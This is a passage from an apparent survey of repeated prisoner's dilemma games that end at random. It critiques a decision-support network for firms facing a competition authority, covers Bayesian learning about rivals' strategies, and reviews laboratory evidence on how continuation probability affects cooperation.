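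In the second market, where products are differentiated, a firm can go on cooperating even if the game may well stop, because it has less to gain by defecting. Undercutting a cooperative rival gains 10 in the second market and 50 in the first, while winning back its cooperation costs about the same in both, 100 and 110. Mortera and colleagues instead argue that mutual defection is a weaker punishment when products are differentiated, but a weaker punishment would make defection more attractive.

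More generally, the mistake also doesn't change Firm2's choice if Firm2 can see that Firm1 has stopped before making its own move. In the published network, Firm2 can then choose any move without losing any payoff, and Firm1 will copy it, so Firm2's later earnings don't depend on what it did before the stop. After a permanent stop, Firm2 earns nothing, whatever its earlier moves. Since Firm2 can't affect the chance of a stop, it has no reason to play differently in the two versions while the game is on.

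The wrong totals can change Firm2's decision once it has a third option. Suppose that at s = 0.9435 it could leave this market and earn 200 elsewhere. In the published network, staying is worth 394.72, so Firm2 would stay. With a permanent stop, staying is worth 163.14, so Firm2 would do better to leave.

The value of a stopped round matters in the same way. A payoff of 0 makes sense when products are identical, because once the authority separated two firms, they would compete and earn nothing. In the differentiated market they would earn 100 a round by competing, but a stopped round still pays 0. Raising that payoff to 100 would increase both totals at s = 0.9435 by about 283 and leave the lead at −4.35.

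### The last round is known

Even with the corrected table, a tit-for-tat rival can't retaliate after round four, the last round, so Firm2's best plan is to cooperate three times and then defect. The published 443.40 is the value of that plan. Cooperating in all four rounds would earn 394.33 in the same network, so the final defection accounts for about 49 of the total reported for cooperation.

That doesn't make the total wrong, but the model doesn't show two tit-for-tat players sustaining collusion, because Firm2's best plan isn't tit-for-tat. The two firms' strategies also aren't in equilibrium. If Firm2 cooperates three times and then defects, and the authority never intervenes, Firm1 earns 100 + 100 + 100 − 10 = 290 by playing tit-for-tat. It could earn 450 by defecting in every round, because Firm2's plan doesn't respond to Firm1's moves.

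Mortera and colleagues argue that the two firms' identical best choices form an equilibrium. This is true for a single round, but not for the repeated game. Each firm's best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate three times and then defect, but if both firms do this, either would earn more by defecting a round earlier. Because the game stops permanently after at most four rounds, backward induction shows that the only equilibrium outcome is mutual defection in every round.

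The article doesn't include a final payoff to represent the rounds after the fourth, so its results don't carry over to a game with no known end.

### An authority that ignores what the firms do

In the network, the authority's decision depends on features of the market, not on the firms' moves. Two firms that compete fiercely are as likely to face intervention as two that collude. The authority therefore discourages collusion only by making the next round less certain, as a ten-sided die would.

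Economists who study cartels usually make the opposite assumption. In Harrington (2003), the authority can detect a cartel only if the firms form one. Detection ends collusion for good, and each firm pays a fine and then earns a fixed profit in every later period. Harrington has also studied cartels whose chance of detection depends on how sharply they change their prices, and found that these cartels raise prices gradually.

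Suppose, for example, that the authority can intervene only after a round in which Firm2 cooperates. With identical products and a permanent stop, opening with cooperation earns the same as before. Opening with defection now earns 150 + 232.49 = 382.49 whatever s is, because Firm2 is certain to reach round two. The advantage of opening with cooperation falls from 60 − 110s to about 60 − 342s, so Firm2 should cooperate only if s is below about 0.18, down from 0.55.

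The recommendation for a market with entry barriers, a large rise in the index and strong buyers now changes from cooperation to defection. At s = 0.2915, cooperation earns 342.66 and defection earns 382.49.

The mistake in the table now affects the choice as well. If a stop cancelled only one round, the lead would be 60 − 100s, and Firm2 would cooperate at any s below 0.6, because losing one round's profit is a much weaker deterrent than an end to the collusion. A fine would now affect the choice too. When the firms' conduct doesn't affect intervention, Firm2 expects to pay the same fine whichever way it opens. When only cooperation leads to intervention, a fine of 100 would lower the limit on s from 0.18 to about 0.14.

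Mortera and colleagues use the word "merger" for both a formal request to merge and secret collusion, and they estimate the chance of intervention from merger cases. A completed merger leaves one firm, with no rival to undercut. Two firms that collude secretly can still undercut each other, but the chance that the authority blocks a merger it knows about is weak evidence of the chance that it discovers a secret agreement.

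### Does an intervention end the game?

Recent figures suggest that the Italian authority, AGCM, seldom stops a merger. According to its *Statistics on activities*, AGCM examined 579 mergers from 2019 to 2025, approved 30 of them subject to conditions and prohibited none. In the first half of 2026, according to its *Statistiche sull'attività svolta*, it examined 46 mergers, approved three with conditions and prohibited none.

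If approval with conditions counts as an intervention, the rate for 2019 to 2025 is about 5 percent, but in all 30 cases the merger could go ahead in some form. An accurate model would then need a third outcome besides continuing and stopping, in which the firms continue with lower payoffs.

The 5 percent isn't directly comparable with the estimated 1.9 percent, because AGCM counts mergers while Mortera and colleagues count affected markets. The law was also amended in 2021, 2022 and 2023, according to Freshfields' *In brief* (2026), a law firm's guide to Italian merger control. A firm considering a merger today would need new estimates, even if it kept the network's structure.

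### Using the network to advise one firm

The lack of an equilibrium matters less if the model is meant to advise Firm2. Mortera and colleagues call it a decision support system, and an adviser can work out what Firm2 should do, given Firm2's beliefs about Firm1, without solving Firm1's problem.

Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, defend this approach, which they call *adversarial risk analysis*. They object that equilibrium analysis usually assumes that the players know each other's beliefs, and that a game can have several equilibria with no clear way to choose between them. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has this second problem whenever δ is high enough for cooperation. An adviser to one side needs the probabilities of the rival's actions (the table for Firm1* in the network), the probabilities of the outcomes that follow (the authority's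 network), and the client's payoffs (the table of profits).

Banks and colleagues consider the rival's actions the hardest of the three to estimate. Mortera and colleagues have data on the authority but none on how a firm like Firm1 responds to being undercut. Tit-for-tat is an assumption here, so the totals show what Firm2 should do if it already believes its rival plays that way.

Banks and colleagues recommend working out the rival's likely actions from its point of view. This casts doubt on tit-for-tat in round four, because a rival who knows that the game ends there has no reason to cooperate. If Firm1 copies Firm2 in rounds two and three but always defects in round four, Firm2 should defect from round three onwards. With identical products, a permanent stop and the ordinary chance of intervention, Firm2's expected total then falls from 436.02 to 342.49. Opening with cooperation still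 beats opening with defection, by 57.92, because Firm2 has a reason to cooperate in round two.

The advice about the opening move is therefore more reliable than the totals. It holds despite the mistake in the table, and even if the rival defects at the end. An adviser can work it out from two payoff differences and the chance that round two takes place. The advice no longer holds if an authority reacts to collusion, so a firm using the network should first find out whether its own conduct affects the chance of intervention.

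## Uncertainty about the rival's rule and about the stopping chance

The advice so far assumes that Firm2 knows its rival's rule. Mortera and colleagues also let Firm2 be unsure of it. They replace the fixed tit-for-tat table with a reactive strategy (α_C, α_D), where α_C is the rival's chance of cooperating after Firm2 cooperates and α_D is its chance of cooperating after Firm2 defects.

Each pair is a point in a square, with always defect at the corner (0, 0), tit-for-tat at (1, 0) and always cooperate at (1, 1). The remaining corner, (0, 1), is the reverse of tit-for-tat. Generous tit-for-tat lies on the edge between tit-for-tat and always cooperate. Grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift aren't reactive strategies, so a player whose beliefs cover only the square can never infer that the rival is using either.

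### Firm2's totals against an uncertain rival

The table gives Firm2's expected totals for identical products and the ordinary 0.0189 chance of intervention. The last two columns give these totals under different assumptions about whether Firm2 sees its rival's current move before choosing its own in rounds two to four.

| Rival (α_C, α_D) | Published: cooperate / defect | Firm2 sees the current move | Firm2 doesn't see it |
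|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.25) | 388 / 337 | 388.4 / 337.4 | 388.4 / 337.4 |
| (0.8, 0.25) | 316 / 286 | 315.8 / 286.4 | 315.8 / 286.4 |
| (0.6, 0.25) | 250 / 238 | 250.4 / 238.4 | 243.2 / 235.4 |
| (0.4, 0.25) | 193 / 203 | 193.2 / 202.6 | 179.9 / 187.8 |
| (0.4, 0.1) | 179 / 172 | 179.1 / 172.1 | 170.6 / 168.2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 443 / 385 | 443.4 / 385.5 | 443.4 / 385.5 |

At α_D = 0.25, Firm2 should open with cooperation if α_C is 0.6 and with defection if it is 0.4. In both cases the rival is equally likely to cooperate or defect in round one, so opening with cooperation lowers Firm2's payoff in that round by 50 or 10, an average of 30. It also raises the probability that the rival cooperates in round two by α_C − α_D, which is 0.35 when α_C is 0.6 and 0.15 when it is 0.4. From round two onward, this increase is worth about 42 to Firm2 in the first case and about 21 in the second. If α_D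 falls to 0.1, the rival is less forgiving, and cooperation is the better opening even at α_C = 0.4.

The tit-for-tat row isn't directly comparable with the others, because its rival is certain to cooperate in round one. With a coin toss for the first move, tit-for-tat would give 388.4 and 310.5. The whole difference of 55 between 443 and the 388 in the top row therefore comes from the opening move, and isn't evidence that Firm2 does better against a rival who never forgives.

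### Does Firm2 see its rival's move?

The row for (0.4, 0.25) shows what Firm2 knows when it decides. In round four, Firm2 defects and earns 150 if the rival cooperates and nothing otherwise. Cooperating in round three raises the chance of earning that 150 from 0.25 to 0.4, which is worth about 22 after accounting for the chance that the game stops before round four.

If Firm2 can see the rival cooperating in round three, it defects, because cooperating too would cost it 50. If it sees the rival defecting, it cooperates, because cooperating costs only 10. In round two, it also does the opposite of what its rival is doing. Its totals come to 193.2 and 202.6, which match the published 193 and 203.

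If Firm2 can't see the current move, it must decide using averages. If it cooperated in the previous round, cooperating again costs 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 10 = 26, so it defects. If it defected, cooperating costs 20, so it cooperates. The totals are then 179.9 and 187.8, well below the published totals.

So the published figures don't describe simultaneous moves. The arrow from Firm1 into the decision lets Firm2 move second from round two onwards, although Mortera and colleagues write that they implement simultaneity by making Firm1 a random variable and Firm2 the decision-maker. The difference can't show up in the tit-for-tat results or in the rows with α_C at 0.8 or 1, because Firm2's best plan in all of them is to cooperate in rounds two and three and defect in round four, whatever it sees.

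Removing the arrow doesn't change which opening is better in any of these rows, though at (0.4, 0.1) cooperation's lead shrinks from 7.0 to 2.4. If the arrow also applies in round one, Firm2's best plan at (0.4, 0.25) is to do the opposite of its rival's opening move as well, with an expected total of 207.9. Neither published total for that row matches this value.

### One unknown for the whole game, or a new one each round

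The nodes for α_C, α_D and δ belong to the template for a single round, so each copy of the round has its own. This makes no difference if the analyst enters the same known value in every copy. But if the value is uncertain, separate nodes amount to drawing a new value each round, and Firm2 cannot learn anything about the next draw from earlier rounds.

Mortera and colleagues report one case like this, in which α_C could be anything above 0.5 and α_D anything below 0.5. The totals are 313 for cooperating and 280 for defecting, about the same as for a rival with α_C fixed at 0.79 and α_D at 0.21. Firm2 faces the same average rival in every round, regardless of how the rival has behaved.

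To let Firm2 learn, the modeller must place one parameter node outside the copies, with an arrow to every round. Suppose δ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. The chance of a second round is the average, 0.70, whether the node is shared or copied into each round. The case δ = 0.9 contributes 0.45 of that 0.70, and the case δ = 0.5 contributes 0.25. If the node is shared and the game continues, the probability that δ is 0.9 rises to 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64. The chance of a third round is then 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 0.76.

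| Round just played | Shared node: probability that δ is 0.9 | Shared node: chance of another round | Separate nodes: chance of another round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The die stays the same throughout, and only the player's estimate of it changes. With a shared node, the expected game length is six rounds, the average of two rounds at δ = 0.5 and ten at δ = 0.9. With separate nodes, it is 3.3 rounds. Two steady cooperators with the standard payoffs would therefore expect 18 points each with a shared node and 10 each with separate nodes.

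Whether the graph uses one shared node for δ or a separate node for each round can also change the best reply to tit-for-tat. Suppose δ is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9. The chance of a second round is then 0.6, below the 2/3 needed to deter a defection. With separate nodes, the chance of another round stays at 0.6, so the best reply is to alternate between defecting and cooperating. With a shared node, the chance rises to 0.75 once the game reaches round two, so the best reply is to defect in round one and cooperate in every later round.

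If both players hold the same belief about a shared δ, they are in effect playing one of the games in *Payoff Control in Repeated Games*, where the chance of continuing varies from round to round. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives the same pattern in continuous time. In its model, a reward may vanish at a constant but unknown rate, and the belief about that rate follows a gamma distribution with parameters α₀ and β₀. After the reward has survived for a time t, the expected rate is α₀/(β₀ + t). This rate falls as t grows, and the discounting is hyperbolic instead of exponential.

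A belief that every value of δ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, though apparently neutral, makes the game's expected length infinite. Under this belief, the game reaches round t with probability 1/t, so the chance of another round is 1/2 after the first, 2/3 after the second and 3/4 after the third. The expected length is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without bound even though the game is certain to end. An analyst who wants finite totals has to give less weight to values of δ near 1.

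Players may also know different things about the future. In *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (2014), each player has a private type that fixes their discount factor and their beliefs about the other player. With that paper's payoffs, grim trigger is an equilibrium if both players know that both factors are at least 1/3. When the factors are private, a player's own patience isn't enough to sustain cooperation, because they may still expect an impatient rival to defect.

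People can also learn about a game's likely length from earlier games. In *The Shadow of the Past*, Leopold-Wildburger had teams play repeated prisoner's dilemmas without telling them the length or the continuation probability, and twice matched each team with a new opponent. The teams apparently came to treat the game as having a finite horizon. A diagram of this learning needs a parameter shared across matches as well as rounds.

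### What mutual cooperation can't reveal

Learning about the rival's rule is harder than learning about δ, because what a player sees depends on what the player does. Tit-for-tat and always-cooperate both cooperate in every round against a player who never defects, so a hundred rounds of mutual cooperation don't change the odds between them.

The same thing happens inside the square. Suppose all values of α_C and α_D are equally likely at first. After ten rounds of mutual cooperation, the player has seen nine cooperative replies to cooperation, which raises the estimate of α_C from 1/2 to 10/11 and leaves the estimate of α_D at 1/2.

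To find out which rule the rival follows, the player has to defect. For example, with δ = 0.8 and the standard payoffs, the player could defect in round one and cooperate in round two. If the rival defects in round two, it must be playing tit-for-tat, and the player cooperates from then on. If the rival cooperates in round two, the player can safely defect for the rest of the game.

| | Rival plays tit-for-tat | Rival always cooperates |
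|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate throughout** | 15 | 15 |
| **Test in round one** | 14.6 | 23.4 |

The test loses 0.4 points against tit-for-tat and gains 8.4 against an unconditional cooperator. It therefore raises the expected score if the chance that the rival is an unconditional cooperator is more than 1 in 22.

This gain exists only if the model lets the player learn about the rival's rule. Suppose the rival is an unconditional cooperator with probability 0.1 and a tit-for-tat player otherwise. If all rounds share one node for the rival's rule, the test earns 0.9 × 14.6 + 0.1 × 23.4 = 15.48 points on average, so the player should defect in round one. If the rule is drawn afresh each round, the rival is a generous tit-for-tat player with α_D = 0.1. A forgiven defection then doesn't help predict whether the rival will forgive the next one, so a single defection earns 14.84, and the player should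 cooperate throughout. Both models give the same probabilities for the rival's first reply to a defection, but the player's best choice differs. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* uses a node that selects the model a rival is using, and a node of this kind can represent the shared version.

The test is much riskier if the rival might be using grim trigger. After the first retaliation, the player can't yet tell grim trigger from tit-for-tat, so it cooperates once more, gets 0 again and then has to defect from then on. It expects about 7.6 points, instead of the 15 it would have expected without the test.

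Mistakes can supply the missing evidence without a deliberate test. *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kim, Choi and Baek, 2021) considers an observer who watches pairs of players that all use the same rule in a very long game with rare mistakes. The observer can recognise two tit-for-tat players because their mistakes lead to all four results of a round equally often. Unconditional cooperators are harder to recognise. If the observer sees far fewer rounds than it usually takes for a mistake to happen, they look the same as players using win-stay lose-shift or a rule that defects only after mutual defection, so the observer's beliefs about these three rules stay at their starting values.

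Nearly constant defection is just as ambiguous, because it could come from constant defectors, from grim-trigger players after a mistake, or from players who cooperate only when the last two moves differed. Kim and colleagues find that an observer who considers these three equally likely does best to play win-stay lose-shift, provided cooperating costs less than 16/33 of the benefit to the other player. An observer who knew that the others always defect would defect too. In this model, uncertainty about the rule can therefore start cooperation in a population of defectors.

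### How much a short game can teach

A random stop often ends the game before the evidence arrives. At δ = 0.8, one test in five gets no reply because the game stops after round one. Some pairs of rules take longer to separate than others, even if the rival makes no mistakes and the player tests it as early as possible:

| Rules to tell apart | First round in which moves can differ | Games that get there, δ = 0.5 | Games that get there, δ = 0.8 | Games that get there, δ = 0.9 |
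|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat and always defect | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tit-for-tat and always cooperate | 2 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Tit-for-tat and grim trigger | 3 | 25% | 64% | 81% |
| Tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift | 3 | 25% | 64% | 81% |

Rules that involve chance take even longer to identify. A generous tit-for-tat player who forgives one defection in six will often retaliate several times in a row. The chance that such a player retaliates every time falls below 5 percent only after 17 defections. At δ = 0.8, only about one game in 44 is long enough to show 17 replies, and the other player would have to defect in all of the first 17 rounds to see them.

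*Inferring to C or not to C* (Patra, Sengupta and colleagues, 2023) simulates a player who uses Bayes' rule to learn the rival's position in the square. The player starts with a uniform belief over a grid of possible pairs, updates it after every round, and then uses the most probable pair as its own rule. The paper calls this *Bayesian tit-for-tat*. Against a rival at (0.8, 0.3), the belief is closer to the true pair after 500 rounds than after 50. But with δ = 0.8, only about one game in 56,000 reaches round 50.

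Their formula also uses less evidence than the player has. It weights α_C and α_D by the probability that the player cooperated in the last round, although the player knows which move it made. If that probability were always 1/2, the formula would depend only on the average of α_C and α_D, so the player could never tell tit-for-tat from a rival who tosses a coin. With the actual moves, the player could tell them apart at once.

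Bayesian tit-for-tat copies its estimate of the rival's rule rather than looking for the best reply, but Patra and colleagues find that it can resist many reactive strategies. A less cooperative version resists more of them, while a more generous version does better when the benefit of cooperation is large relative to its cost. *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) extends the model to games in which defection can deplete a shared resource. In these games, Bayesian tit-for-tat can increase cooperation and keep the resource in its better state more often, if ordinary tit-for-tat is absent from the population.

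In Galla's *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (2011), players choose among always defect, always cooperate and tit-for-tat, and estimate what their opponents do from a limited number of moves. Always defect is the only strict equilibrium, but errors in these estimates can keep the players cycling between cooperation and defection.

### Predicting the next move

A model can predict a player's moves well without identifying the player's rule. *Predicting Plans and Actions in Two-Player Repeated Games* (Mathema, Goodrich and Crandall, 2020) presents a Bayesian graphical model of S#, an algorithm that learns to cooperate by switching among built-in strategies called experts. Before each move, the players can send each other non-binding messages.

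The model keeps a probability for each of S#'s possible internal states. It updates these probabilities twice per round, after the players' messages and again after their moves. Unlike a model with a single fixed (α_C, α_D), it can represent the player changing strategy during the game.

Mathema and colleagues tested the model on records of 24 games, half between two people and half between a person and S#. It predicted about 89 percent of S#'s moves and 88 percent of people's. It also predicted about 88 percent of S#'s plans, meaning whether the expert in charge was meant to lead the other player or follow. All the games lasted 51 rounds, so the records were much longer than most random-stop games would provide.

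Assuming that everyone played tit-for-tat predicted moves nearly as well as the Bayesian model did. In half of the 48 player records, the player repeated the same move for more than three-quarters of the game, and tit-for-tat predicts a long run of mutual cooperation perfectly, whatever rule produced it. In the more varied records, the Bayesian model did significantly better than the fixed rules. Its accuracy was lowest, at 68 percent, for people who often announced one move and made another, and rose to 71 percent when the model ignored their messages.

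People seem to be good at predicting what the other player will do. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021) asked players in a laboratory for their expectations. The players were generally accurate, though a little too pessimistic early in games with a random stop.

### Estimating rules from records of play

Economists usually estimate which rules a group of people use, because one person's record contains little evidence. The standard tool is the *strategy frequency estimation method*. The analyst lists candidate rules and assumes that each person follows one of them, with occasional mistakes. The method then finds the share of people who follow each rule, and the rate of mistakes, that make the observed moves most probable.

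Suppose people follow their rule 90 percent of the time, and someone cooperates in all four rounds of a game although the partner defected, only in round two. Always cooperate fits every move, so the probability of this record under that rule is 0.9⁴, or 0.656. Tit-for-tat does not fit round three, so the probability is 0.9³ × 0.1, or 0.073. Grim trigger does not fit rounds three and four, so the probability is 0.008. The record is nine times as probable under always cooperate as under tit-for-tat. If the partner had never defected, the probability would have been 0.656 under all three rules. Records of games without a defection by the partner can therefore show how many people use one of the three rules, but not how many use each.

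Adding candidates makes this worse. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), which applies the method to people playing against an AI or another person, includes only the most commonly observed rules. Its game histories are fairly short, and a long list of candidates could fit the noise or leave the shares undetermined.

To check the method, an experimenter needs to know which rules people really used. In *Strategy choice in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) had people in random-stop games state their strategies, and compared these with strategies estimated only from round-by-round choices. The estimates matched the stated strategies fairly well, but only under certain conditions.

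Such conditions seem necessary because many games are too short to distinguish the strategies. At δ = 0.5, three-quarters of games end before tit-for-tat and grim trigger can make different moves, and the rest are informative only if the partner defects early enough. The results also depend on which strategies are on the list of candidates. If people played generous tit-for-tat and the list didn't include it, the method would have to describe them as a mixture of tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators and people making mistakes.

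People face the same ambiguity when they infer a rule from a record of play. In *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, participants built models to fit histories of the prisoner's dilemma. They identified unconditional rules and rules that punish defection. When several rules fitted a history equally well, they tended to choose one that punishes, so they would be more likely to infer tit-for-tat than "always cooperate" from a run of unbroken cooperation.

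## What people and language models do when the game may stop

Theory shows for which values of δ cooperation can be an equilibrium, but not whether people will cooperate once δ is high enough, or whether those who do will play tit-for-tat. Experimenters have been testing these questions since 1978, when Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan first ended a laboratory game at random.

### Two early experiments

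Roth and Murnighan had each person play one repeated game at each of three continuation probabilities. In 1983 they published a second experiment with more people and twelve versions of the payoffs. The table gives the percentage who cooperated in the first round:

| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978, 121 people | 19 | 29.75 | 36.36 |
| 1983, 252 people | 17.83 | 37.48 | 29.07 |

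With the 1978 payoffs, grim trigger and tit-for-tat can each sustain cooperation in equilibrium only if δ is at least 1/3, a condition met by the two higher values tested but not the lowest. Cooperation rose only slightly with δ. At δ = 0.895, where a game lasts nine or ten rounds on average, almost two-thirds of the players still defected in the first round. In the 1983 experiment, cooperation peaked at δ = 0.5 and fell at higher δ. Roth later called the results "equivocal".

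Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), points out two weaknesses in these experiments. The participants played against the experimenter instead of each other, and the experimenter followed either tit-for-tat or grim trigger. They also weren't paid in proportion to their points. The best player won a prize, so a high total was only useful if it beat the other participants' totals.

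### Dice against fixed lengths

In Dal Bó's experiment, 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played each other for money. In half the sessions, somebody rolled a four-sided die after each round to determine whether the game continued, with the probability of continuing, δ, set at 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, the games had a known length of one, two or four rounds, matching the average lengths of the random games. No pair met twice, and each person played up to ten games under each condition.

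Without the fixed-length games, a rise in cooperation would be hard to interpret, because people might simply cooperate more in longer games. The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves from the fourth game on, after most of the initial learning:

| Random end | All rounds | Round 1 | Known end | All rounds | Round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 1 round | 10.3 | 10.3 |
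| δ = 1/2 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 2 rounds | 10.1 | 13.3 |
| δ = 3/4 | 37.6 | 46.2 | 4 rounds | 21.4 | 34.6 |

Cooperation at δ = 3/4 was four times as common as in the single game. First-round cooperation was also more common than in games of exactly four rounds, although both had the same expected length. By round four the gap was much wider, with cooperation at 34.6 percent in the random games and 10.6 percent in the fixed ones. When asked for the expected length at δ = 1/2 and δ = 3/4, players guessed 1.96 and 3.81 rounds on average, slightly below the correct 2 and 4, so overestimating the length of the random games does not explain the extra cooperation.

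Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs, chosen so that their thresholds fall on either side of 1/2:

| | T | R | P | S | Lowest δ for grim trigger | Lowest δ for tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 100 | 65 | 35 | 10 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Second set | 100 | 75 | 45 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

At δ = 1/2, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium outcome only with the second set. Both players cooperated in 18.8 percent of rounds with that set and in 3.2 percent with the first. (The article's introduction says less than 3 percent, but its table gives 3.17.) The second set also makes defection less tempting, which might raise cooperation whatever the equilibria are, but the gap was large only at δ = 1/2, where the theory predicts one. In the single game, mutual cooperation was slightly rarer with the second set. At δ = 3/4, where it is an equilibrium outcome with both sets, the rates were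 close, at 25.6 and 20.7 percent.

The results gave less support to a more specific prediction. With the first set at δ = 1/2, players could sustain an equilibrium in which they take turns exploiting each other, so rounds in which only one player cooperated should have been more common than with the second set. They were slightly more common, at 28.6 percent against 25.5 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

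The order of the conditions also affected cooperation. At δ = 1/2, people cooperated in 38 percent of moves if they had just played at δ = 3/4, and in 15 percent if they had just played single games. This difference is larger than the one between single games and δ = 1/2 in the table. The thresholds don't account for what players did in earlier games with other people.

### Experience makes δ matter more

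Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 later studies, with 2,415 people, 157,170 choices and 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. Studies that one or both of them co-wrote supplied 73 percent of the people, but they found the same main results using only other researchers' data.

They used the pooled data to estimate how often people would open with cooperation if they had Roth and Murnighan's payoffs and could play several games:

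| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

In the first game, raising δ from its lowest to its highest value increases cooperation by about 14 percentage points, close to the 17 that Roth and Murnighan observed. In the fifteenth game, the increase is 61 points. So the early experiments probably found a weak effect because the players had no time to learn. The last row is less certain than the others because fewer than half of the people played fifteen games.

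Two kinds of experience change how a person opens the next game, even against a new partner. A person whose last partner opened with cooperation is 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate. A previous game of fifteen rounds instead of five adds another 6 points. The first effect makes sense if people are learning how cooperative the others in the room are. The second is odder, because when δ is known, the length of one game gives no information about the length of the next. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that some people don't know the expected length, or that they learn from a long game how much cooperation can be worth.

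### Why being an equilibrium is not enough

In the pooled data, cooperation rises to about half once δ passes the threshold, short of the nearly 100 percent we would expect if people always cooperated when an equilibrium allowed it.

One reason is that defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, so a player has to guess which one the partner will play. The break-even share calculated earlier is the share of tit-for-tat players above which tit-for-tat earns more than constant defection. It is the same for grim trigger, which earns as much as tit-for-tat against a copy of itself and against a constant defector. Dal Bó and Fréchette treat this share as how sure a player must be that the partner will cooperate. If the share is 0.8, for example, cooperating is worthwhile only for a player who is at least 80 percent sure of this.

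Economists call cooperation *risk dominant* if it is the better choice for a player who thinks the two types equally likely, so that the break-even share is at most one half. This requires

δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

With the standard payoffs, that is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for grim trigger to be an equilibrium. The table shows how often people opened with cooperation in the pooled data:

| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
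|---|---|---|---|
| Not an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| An equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Not risk dominant | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Risk dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Risk dominance predicts how often people cooperate somewhat better than the equilibrium condition does, but it still leaves a lot unexplained. When cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk dominant, people cooperate about as rarely as in single games. When it is risk dominant, the cooperation rate depends on how far the break-even share is below one half.

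Two conditions at δ = 0.875 illustrate this, with payoffs scaled so that R = 1 and P = 0. In the first, T was 1.33 and S was −0.33, which gives a break-even share of 5 percent, and 86 percent of people opened their seventh game with cooperation. In the second, T was 1.5 and S was −3.5, so defecting was only slightly more tempting, but the loss from being exploited was about ten times as large. The break-even share was 35 percent, and only about a third of people cooperated.

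The threshold for grim trigger, (T − R)/(T − P), doesn't contain S, so it can't explain that difference. S appears in tit-for-tat's second threshold, (T − R)/(R − S), but its effect there is in the opposite direction. A player who defects against tit-for-tat has to accept S for a round to win back cooperation, so a lower S makes defecting less attractive and reduces the required δ. People seem to worry more about being exploited in the first round than about what they would lose by making amends later.

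### Which rules people choose

When Dal Bó and Fréchette asked people to state their strategies, always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together made up the majority in every condition. They used two sets of payoffs. Scaled to R = 1 and P = 0, the high-temptation set has T = 3.57 and S = −1.86, and the low-temptation set has T = 1.09 and S = −0.57. The table gives the percentage of people choosing each rule:

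| Temptation | δ | Always defect | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Suspicious tit-for-tat | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.5 | 53 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 0 |
| High | 0.75 | 47 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| High | 0.9 | 14 | 17 | 39 | 7 | 2 |
| High | 0.95 | 22 | 6 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 0.5 | 25 | 36 | 19 | 3 | 3 |
| Low | 0.75 | 12 | 35 | 30 | 0 | 8 |

A higher δ mostly moves people from constant defection to rules that reward cooperation. Under high temptation, tit-for-tat's share rises from 5 percent at δ = 0.5 to 39 percent at δ = 0.9. It drops at δ = 0.95, but only 36 people played that condition.

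Risk dominance fits the jump between δ = 0.75 and δ = 0.9 better than tit-for-tat's own threshold does. It requires a δ of about 0.82 for both tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and neither rule was common below that value, while both gained above it. Tit-for-tat's own threshold is about 0.9 with these payoffs. Grim trigger's is only 0.72, yet grim trigger was no more popular than tit-for-tat at δ = 0.75.

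People show no consistent preference between tit-for-tat and grim trigger, even though grim trigger is subgame perfect whenever δ meets its threshold and tit-for-tat rarely is. Across 17 sets of results, some from stated strategies and others estimated from moves, tit-for-tat's share ranges from 5 to 55 percent. Win-stay lose-shift, which did well in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, never has a sizeable share.

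The split between tit-for-tat and grim trigger is also the least reliable part of these figures. At δ = 0.75 with low temptation, an earlier study of different people estimated from their moves that 55 percent used tit-for-tat and 2 percent used grim trigger. The shares based on stated strategies are 30 and 35 percent. The combined shares, 57 and 65 percent, are much closer. The two rules are hard to tell apart from moves because they make the same moves until somebody returns to cooperation after defecting, which seldom happens in a game where most people cooperate.

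### Are people looking ahead?

Reuben and Suetens tested whether people cooperate because they are kind or enjoy returning a favour, rather than because they expect a later reward. They had players choose one move in case the current round was the last and another in case it wasn't. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that players in this experiment cooperated more when the game might go on. Few cooperated in a last round even when told that their partner was cooperating, so simple reciprocity explains little of the cooperation.

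Other studies in the survey support the same conclusion. How much people give in a *dictator game*, where one person divides money with a stranger who has no say, predicts whether they cooperate in a repeated game only when that game has no cooperative equilibrium. When asked, most players said their main aim was to earn the most points in the long run.

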